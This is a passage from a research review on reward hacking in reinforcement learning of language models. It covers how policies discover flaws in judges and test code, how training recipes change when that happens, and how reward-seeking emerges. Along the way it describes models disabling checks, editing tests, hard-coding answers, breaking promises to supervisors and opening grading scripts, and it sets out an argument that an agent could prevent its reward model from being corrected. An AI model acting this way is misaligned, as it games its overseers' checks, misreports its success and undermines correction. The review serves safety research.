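Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns, but policies can also find such flaws unaided. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model using a rule-based check backed by the same fine-tuned judge. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, but a GPT-4o check showed no matching improvement. Most of the exploits were single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

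In a separate test, that judge accepted gibberish on only 10.6% of problems and claims of authority on 35%, so its false-positive rates would not have singled out gibberish as a likely exploit. The policy may have exploited gibberish because a base model could plausibly produce garbled text more often than a false claim of authority, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how often it produces either.

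*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that propensity matters, though it concerns a loophole in test code rather than an error in a learned judge. The researchers gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the answer. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Several of the others also learned to cheat after fine-tuning on data in which about 1.2% of examples contained cheating. When the researchers varied this share between 5% and 20% in a dataset of fixed size, cheating was slowest to emerge at the lowest share in all three small models they tested.

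That fine-tuning may also have taught the models which loophole to use. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the cheating examples almost always disabled the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen them changed the puzzle's target number. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after the same fine-tuning.

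Very low propensities are also hard to measure. For a 300-step run, 4,000 samples were enough, because any pattern with enough exposure to win a main run would appear in them about 30 times. A longer run gives rarer patterns more time to emerge. A pattern absent from all 4,000 samples could still have an exposure as high as 0.19. The timing formula would put the onset of such a pattern at around step 1,600, but this is a rough extrapolation from patterns with at least ten times the exposure, and correct answers might displace the pattern before then.

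The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would use rare exploits without waiting for them to appear. It started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and scaled this rate down according to how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 600 and 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that the chosen openings did not cover. Trends in the estimates predicted which types of exploit would become common. But this test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not, and it used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

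Exposure can rank only the patterns that someone has listed. Lyu and colleagues' detectors cover only the 14 patterns that the researchers planted, and a larger policy might find others. The list may also miss the weaknesses of newer judges. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer judge that the researchers considered, accepted only two of the 14 strings, on 1.5% and 0.4% of problems. They did not train against it because its highest exposure would have been below 0.17. That rules out rapid exploitation of these strings, but the judge may have other flaws.

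A policy's propensity to cheat may also not reflect everything it has learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that among checkpoints that still rarely cheated, those that better understood what the reward would accept went on to cheat more. In *SimHack*, a policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes had a later onset.

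## Which training choices make discovery earlier or later?

Lyu and colleagues used the same training settings in every run, so they could trace differences in onset to exposure and prompt difficulty. Developers also choose how many outputs the policy samples, how random those outputs are, how far each update moves the policy and which problems come first. Each choice can change when, or whether, the policy finds a flaw. The best evidence for these effects comes from loopholes in coding tasks, not from errors in learned reward models. The mechanisms should be similar because the policy receives only a score in both cases, but the timings may differ.

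### Forecasting onset from the training recipe

*SimHack*, by Junwei Deng, Alex Bie and Natalia Ponomareva, presents 325 GRPO runs under 33 recipes and a simulator that forecasts the onset of reward hacking. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. The runs trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't show its code. The policy can write its own version and earn full reward for a solution that passes it. In the other 20 runs, the policy can earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

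The simulator reduces the policy to three probabilities for each problem: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It expresses the first two as logits relative to the third, and gives each an offset Δ that starts at zero and records the effect of training. Every simulated step then works as follows:

1. The recipe selects the problems and the number of outputs for each.
2. The simulator draws that many outcomes from each problem's current probabilities.
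3. Each outcome gets an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
4. The simulator combines the advantages of the correct and hacking outcomes into two coefficients, A and b, for each behaviour on every problem, including problems outside the batch. Fitted parameters set how strongly an outcome on one problem affects another.
5. It calculates a change g = A·Δ + b, smooths it over earlier steps with M ← cM + (1 − c)g, and updates the offset with Δ ← Δ + ρM, where ρ follows the learning rate.
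6. Softmax turns the starting logits plus the offsets back into probabilities.

Because Δ is zero at first, only b can start a change, and A then amplifies or dampens it. Suppose the policy initially solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. An offset of 5 for hacking and 0 for correct solutions raises the hacking rate to 60%.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then forecast onset for the larger model under eight recipes. They had ten real runs for each of the eight. They repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five, and compared one group's median onset with the simulator's forecast and with the other group's median.

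| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator's error | Error of estimate from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 outputs per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
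| 64 outputs per problem instead of 16 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run reached onset, since the onset of such runs is recorded as the last step. Without the recipe in that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

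Even a forecast equal to the median of all ten runs would miss by about 12% on average, because that median always lies between the medians of the two groups. The simulator is therefore about as accurate as this test can show. Its advantage is smaller for early onsets, which matter more for deciding when to stop a run. On a measure of error at the 20th percentile, where lower is better, it scored 0.079 and the real runs scored 0.083.

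The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The method also needs the larger model's starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, about a million in total.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, then used the four with the best forecasts in actual training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than under four standard orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, forecast and actual onsets correlated at 0.79. Because all the hand-designed orders were meant to delay hacking, the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from using the simulator to choose among them.

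Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, when few correct solutions remain to compete with hacks.

### Why the starting rate did not determine onset

A higher starting hacking rate sometimes went with a later onset. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lyu and colleagues' results, because exposure describes a single pattern, while an overall hacking rate combines behaviours that spread with behaviours that don't. In runs where the policy could exploit the visible examples, faulty programs that happened to pass them were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

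Hacking can also spread from one problem to another, which the starting rate doesn't measure. In the fitted simulator, the problems with the strongest influence on others included one where the policy's program returned fixed numbers for three inputs and 0 for everything else.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how verifier errors shared across problems affect reinforcement learning, using a model small enough to calculate every output's probability exactly. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted. Afterwards, they made up an average of 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. A single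 run at 56% raised the second average considerably, and the median was 11%. When they gave each problem separate parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

With shared parameters, every problem that accepts a wrong answer pushes its probability up everywhere, and every problem that rejects it pushes it down. In the simplest version of their analysis, the effect of other problems is proportional to

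share of problems that accept the answer − policy's overall acceptance rate.

Lyu and colleagues' refined score also compares a pattern's false-positive rate with the judge's acceptance rate. The comparison is less simple in real models, because problems where the policy often gives the wrong answer have more influence. As the acceptance rate rises, it also becomes harder for a pattern's false-positive rate to exceed it, so a wrong answer can spread early in training and decline later.

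When the task and training recipe stay the same, how often a model produces an exploitable behavior at the start of training predicts when it will begin exploiting the reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in training a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using one particular word.

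| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The rarest word appeared in about 1 story in 640, which is too common to support the company's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. A flaw that occurs in 1 story in 100,000 might never appear in a run of this length. The percentages for the three rarest words match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640, and if those were the counts, even the order of rarity among the three is uncertain.

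### More samples and higher temperature

Sampling more outputs per problem can bring onset forward, as SimHack's runs with 16, 32 and 64 outputs show. One reason is that the policy has more chances to produce a rare exploit. GRPO's normalisation adds another. Suppose an exploit with probability p is the only output in a group of G that earns reward. Its advantage is about √(G − 1). About G × p of all groups contain it, and training averages over the G outputs, so the expected push towards the exploit is roughly

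p · √(G − 1).

Going from 16 to 64 outputs therefore about doubles the push per step, so onset might come in half as many steps but still take twice as many outputs. If onset instead depended on exposure, which grows in proportion to the number of outputs, it would come in a quarter as many steps. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the number of outputs, so we can't tell from their runs which prediction is closer.

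Temperature could matter more for very rare flaws. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, which raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. If reaching a flaw depends on a single choice with odds of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1, the odds become about 1 in 2,200 at temperature 1.2 and about 1 in 520,000 at 0.7. SimHack's runs all used 0.7. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. An exploit that needs a discarded token can't appear until other updates have made that token more likely. Lyu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens.

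This calculation has little experimental support. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared temperatures in reinforcement learning but measured task performance. Early in training, reward and mathematics scores fell at a temperature of 0.6, which the paper attributes partly to the policy repeating poor behavior, while training at 1.2 was more stable. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward came from the entropy of the policy's own token probabilities, and training collapsed into very short answers at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Entropy bonuses, which reward the policy for spreading its probability over more outputs, should also make rare flaws easier to find. Neither study tested such a bonus with a flawed reward model.

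### Learning rate and KL penalty

A higher learning rate makes each rewarded exploit change the policy more. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiments, it could also determine whether wrong answers became more or less common. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, its share of accepted answers rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 60 points at 0.003. The verifier's reward was almost the same at both rates, so anyone choosing a learning rate by training reward could have picked either. These wrong answers were common from the start, so the experiment is more about how far an error spreads than how soon a policy discovers it.

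The number of updates per batch has a similar effect. In the study of intrinsic rewards, making three updates on each batch greatly accelerated a collapse into maximum-length answers.

A KL penalty has no effect at the start of training, when the policy is still identical to the starting policy. It begins to counteract an exploit only as the exploit becomes more common. If an exploit rises from 1 in 10,000 outputs to half of them, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 8.5. Most SimHack runs used β = 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0085, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. Even the strongest setting, β = 0.01, gives a penalty of only 0.085. The researchers varied the penalty but don't report its separate effect on onset.

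Stronger penalties also limit useful learning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that raising the penalty kept outputs closer to human ones but reduced the gains in reward. In the experiments with intrinsic rewards, a KL penalty did not prevent collapse.

The path training takes to a given optimum also matters. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run at β = 0.06 with one at β = 0.3 that periodically replaced the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy. If each round at β = 0.3 reached its optimum, it would multiply an output's weight by exp(r/0.3), and five rounds would multiply it by exp(r/0.06), the same as in the first run. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with replacements had a much higher gold reward.

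### Fine-tuning data and instructions

Among these choices, the clearest causal evidence is for the data used before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, so the successful cheats stayed in and made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, fewer than 200.

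After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained that model, cheating stayed near zero and the model really solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

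A smaller share of cheating examples delayed cheating but did not always lower its final rate. One 3-billion-parameter model eventually cheated about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Another levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share, compared with roughly 45–52% at the higher ones. But once an exploit is common, the mixture may matter little. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, two fine-tuning mixtures produced policies whose accepted outputs were already 56% and 61% hacks, and both reached at least 97% after only 320 sampled responses.

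*Right in the Right Way* used the same puzzles and a set of demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating. Training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating. Adding a learned reward that favours outputs resembling the demonstrations kept cheating minimal and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true result. This presumably worked because most demonstrations were honest.

Instructions in the training prompt can also change propensity, though not always as intended. Prime Intellect gave a hidden reward for the word "silver" and told a 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours. The word took over at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it. The company suspects that mentioning metals in the prompt made related words more likely. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the word also took over earlier with the instruction, at step 53 rather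 than step 66, but each result appears to come from a single run.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a study with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Khalifa and colleagues found that instructions forbidding changes to the tests suppressed cheating, but the stricter version also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero.

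### Larger models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early case that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game, then trained agents of different sizes. As agents became more capable, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly beyond a certain size.

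In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Larger networks kept the cars they controlled stopped on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway go faster. More training steps in an Atari game and finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulation also lowered true reward.

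These abrupt changes appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes, not during a single training run. Tests on a small model may therefore miss an exploit that a larger one can carry out. But when the Atari reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents generally scored better on the real game too. Some agents, though, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

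Model size has no consistent effect in language models. In the Prime Intellect runs without extra instructions, the larger model reached the threshold only two steps later than the smaller one. Among Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models, those that cheated most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, hardly cheated. EleutherAI found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised hacking across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Differences between model families can therefore matter more than size.

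### Bonuses for uncertain outputs

All the methods so far rely on the policy's own randomness to explore, whereas optimistic exploration deliberately seeks outputs whose quality is uncertain. In its standard form, each round fits a reward model to the existing comparisons while adding a bonus that inflates the scores of these uncertain outputs. The policy trains on those scores and generates new outputs, which annotators compare. If an inflated output is bad, the annotators reject it and its score falls in the next round. The method therefore creates temporary errors like those behind dormant flaws, and depends on fresh labels to remove them.

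Some exploration bonuses don't work as intended. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) analyses a bonus equal to the maximum value of the KL-penalised objective, β log Z(x). Adding the same number to every score for a prompt raises this bonus but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the resulting policy. The bonus therefore has no effect on what the policy explores. When KL is replaced with any of several other measures of distance, the bonus favours outputs that were already common.

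The corrected bonus made the policy sample outputs that were less likely under the starting policy. It also helped on hard mathematics problems, where correct answers are rare. When a verifier chose the preferred answers, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62% across three tests. A method that finds rare correct answers could also find rare wrong answers that a judge accepts.

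Whether this exposes a flaw or exploits it depends on who labels the new outputs. An annotator who sees a lone brace will mark it down. A fixed reward model that overrates the brace will label it the better output, and the next round will reinforce the mistake. The theory behind these methods assumes human labels, but Li, Oh and Li's main experiments used a fixed reward model instead, as did Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*.

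Chen and colleagues also used the same reward model for training and evaluation in their main tests, so exploiting an error in it would have counted as an improvement. Their method beat one without a bonus by about 1 point in those tests and by 4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Because AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge and adjusts for length, exploitation can't easily explain the whole gain. The method's answers were about 4% longer, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to slight length exploitation caused by the bonus. Neither paper tested whether the bonus makes a policy find a known flaw earlier.

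*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reverses optimistic exploration for best-of-N sampling by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual outputs. This makes the sampler less likely to select one that the reward model scores too highly, but a large enough penalty would also reject the rare correct answers that optimistic exploration is meant to find.

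## Can a policy find flaws by reasoning instead of by chance?

Exposure ranks flaws by how often the starting policy already produces the outputs they reward. This ranking assumes that the policy must find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A policy that could work out what the reward model overrates might not need to find the exploit by chance, and its earlier outputs would then give little warning.

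### The planning argument

An agent that plans can choose an action it has never tried. It predicts the outcome of each option, estimates the reward for each outcome and takes the option with the highest estimate. If its estimates match the reward model's scores, it will pick the option whose outcome scores highest, even when that score is wrong.

This argument holds even if human feedback is perfect, the reward model fits all of it, and the agent's only goal is a high score. The space of unlabelled outcomes is still vast, and the agent needs to find only one that the reward model overrates. When researchers optimise an image to get the highest possible "dog" score from a classifier, the result is not a picture of a dog. An agent that could read the reward model's weights might run the same kind of search for high-scoring outcomes, then look for actions that lead to them.

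Fresh labels limited exploitation in the Atari experiments, but they are a weaker defence against such an agent. It might carry out a harmful plan in full on its first attempt, before annotators had seen any of it. If it also predicted that annotators would then correct the reward model, preventing the correction would raise its expected score.

A policy can find flaws by reasoning only if it pursues the score itself, rather than just repeating habits the score has reinforced, and has some information about where the reward model is wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that either condition will hold.

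### Learning about flaws from documents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an experiment at Anthropic that supplied the information directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and marking down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and paper abstracts that described these errors as real.

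They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with those 47 errors. Exploiting the other five earned no reward, and they removed imitation examples in which any of the five could have applied. For each error, they measured the share of suitable responses that exploited it, such as the share of recipes that included chocolate.

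Reading the documents barely changed this share. Training on the 47 errors raised it substantially, both for those errors and for the five held-out errors, which training had never reinforced. Two other ways of dividing the errors gave similar results. Without the documents, the model exploited the held-out errors much less, so the effect depended on both the information in the documents and practice at exploiting other errors.

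In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the model also used errors described only in its prompt. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new reward model bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. As training progressed, the model became more likely to adopt the reported preference when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, mathematicians. The difference grew by 11 percentage points.

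Their replication used Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO raised exploitation of both the trained errors and the five held-out ones. Training the model to imitate only the high-reward responses raised exploitation of the trained errors but lowered it for the held-out ones. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out error applied but the response did not exploit it, which would have taught the model not to exploit those errors. Describing the errors only in the prompt had little effect on Llama, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

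These experiments show that a policy can exploit a flaw without ever having earned a reward for it, but not that it can work out a flaw nobody had described. The held-out behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, were also easy for any capable model to produce. Sampling still mattered. Marks and colleagues found that the model could learn the general habit without the imitation stage, but that the stage helped ensure it tried such behaviour during reinforcement learning.

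Training a model on descriptions of reward hacking, without demonstrations, can also change how often it hacks. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary results in which documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack rewards either increased or decreased hacking.

### Does understanding come before exploitation?

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, using an incomplete test program as the reward. The program had three loopholes, one of which accepted an object written to count as equal to anything. The policy saw only the problem statements, with no description of the loopholes. The reward was test code, so the results may not carry over to learned reward models.

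At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two language models graded the answers. The policy could judge correctness from about step 27, predict test results from step 47, and explain exploits from step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began at step 164.

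The paper uses these answers to forecast later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with the lowest combined scores hacked 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with the highest hacked 37% of the time.

The paper's own example suggests that the policy found the exploit by chance and understood it only later, though before hacking was common. At step 40, the policy submitted the object that equals everything and treated it as a valid solution in its written reasoning. By step 140, the policy wrote that the solution was wrong and that the tests would accept it anyway.

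The researchers also copied the policy at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and changed the reward. When they closed two loopholes, the policy moved to the third within 60 steps, and its explanations of the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit rose. When they switched to a complete set of tests, hacking fell to 3%, but the policy's answers about exploits barely changed. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, which had taken 164 steps the first time.

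Sampling could explain much of this. A policy that already hacks often has probably tried all three loopholes, and one that still hacks 3% of the time produces plenty of hacks for training to reinforce. An intervention on the model's internal activity is better evidence that understanding helps cause hacking. Removing the patterns associated with the three abilities cut hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%.

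### Does training make policies pursue the score?

A policy that can predict the reward model's score may not act on the prediction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the preferences of the grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs.

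The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. In the test, the policy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

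| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of its gap came from the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

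Højmark and colleagues found the same trend for harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 evaluations, the policy sided with the grader over users or developers more strongly as training went on. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. The rise was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations, and all the evidence comes from a single training run. They measured how behaviour responds to information about the grader, and they cite earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya for the related finding that explicit reasoning about the grader also increased over this run.

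Learning to exploit one reward may make a policy more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the exploits the models had learned.

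A policy with access to the grader may also find a loophole by reading it, without trial and error. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of samples. A learned reward model has no such script to read, but a judge's rubric could be just as informative if the policy could open it.

### The case that training mostly reweights

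Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly changes how often a policy produces outputs it could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

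The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. In one run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

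Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to the 25 hardest solvable questions in one mathematics set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts. Outside information can therefore extend what a policy does, as the documents about reward model errors also suggest.

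If exploits behave like correct solutions, training should mostly amplify those the starting policy can already produce. But pass@k misses most rare outputs. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so their claim is about what a model produces within a realistic number of samples.

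Their experiments covered open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. Sampling 32 outputs per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still outperformed the trained one when both were given enough attempts. They suggest that better exploration, or tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over several turns, might lead to new solutions.

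A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), accepts the limit for standard training but argues that developers can move it with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. According to the paper, standard training stalls because it has nothing to reinforce when none of the policy's samples solves a problem. Exploits that build up in stages could take a policy past the limit in the same way. The exploits against the Gaia2 judge built up like this, and a sample from the starting policy might have contained only the first step.

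### What to measure before training

If training mostly reweights existing outputs, developers can estimate how likely a policy is to exploit reward model flaws by sampling the starting policy, limited mainly by how many outputs they can check. That estimate may quickly become outdated if the policy can use information about the grader, because exploits of many flaws can become more common at once.

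Suppose that in 0.1% of its outputs, a policy acts on a prediction of what the grader rewards, and that half of those outputs use a certain flaw. The policy also produces the flawed pattern by accident in 0.01% of its outputs. Its propensity to produce the pattern is then about 0.06%, which would give two or three examples in 4,000 samples. If rewards for other exploits raise the share of outputs that act on such predictions to 40%, the propensity rises to about 20%, although the policy has never earned a reward for this flaw. This is an extreme case of how rewarding some outputs can make related ones more likely. Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence of such a link in their Llama model, where a single internal feature was active during several unrelated exploits, from needless decimal places to film recommendations.

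Ordinary sampling measures only the total of 0.06%. To estimate how often the policy would use the flaw if it were pursuing the score, developers can describe the flaw to it, tell it to maximise the score, and count how often it complies. This estimate may be too low, because Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise a grader's stated preference as a test and choose the other option. Partly for that reason, the researchers put the information into training documents instead of the prompt.

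Developers can also check what the policy could have learned. In Anthropic's experiment, four teams examined the finished model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams were given pretraining texts, 1 in 10,000 of which was about reward model errors, and all three found those documents. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. The model could list all 52 errors when asked about the fictional study by name, but that team did not know to ask.

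None of these checks would reveal a flaw that neither the developers nor the training texts describe. The evidence so far suggests that a policy finds such flaws mainly by sampling, so exposure is still the better predictor of the first exploit. After the first exploit, developers need to repeat the estimates during the run, using both samples and questions about the grader. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the combined score on those questions passed its warning level about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

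## What does exploitation do to true quality as training goes on?

When a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, gold reward typically rises at first, because much of what the reward model scores highly really is better. Later it falls while proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve and fitted formulas to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The curve is an average over many prompts, so it can look smooth even when individual flaws spread suddenly.

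### Measuring the curve

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

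"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for 1,000 samples and only about 10 for 60,000.

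Two formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The fitted coefficient α describes the initial rise, and β describes the downward pull. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start of training.

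### Where the curve peaks

Gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in plots, so this example uses round numbers for illustration:

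| | Best-of-N (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.5, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence when the whole gain is lost | 16 | 148 |

Here best-of-N does best with about 147 samples and loses its whole gain at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for a similar gain, as Gao and colleagues also found. A KL divergence that is safe with reinforcement learning can therefore be far past the peak with best-of-N.

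Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model would slow the rise in gold reward but could not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Dormant flaws fit this description, but so does an ordinary bias that stops helping beyond a certain point, and the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish between them. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so a reward model keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

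### The size of the reward model, the data and the policy

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not improve it.

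A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better. For both policies, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This was surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a reward model sooner, as Pan and colleagues' larger agents often did. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

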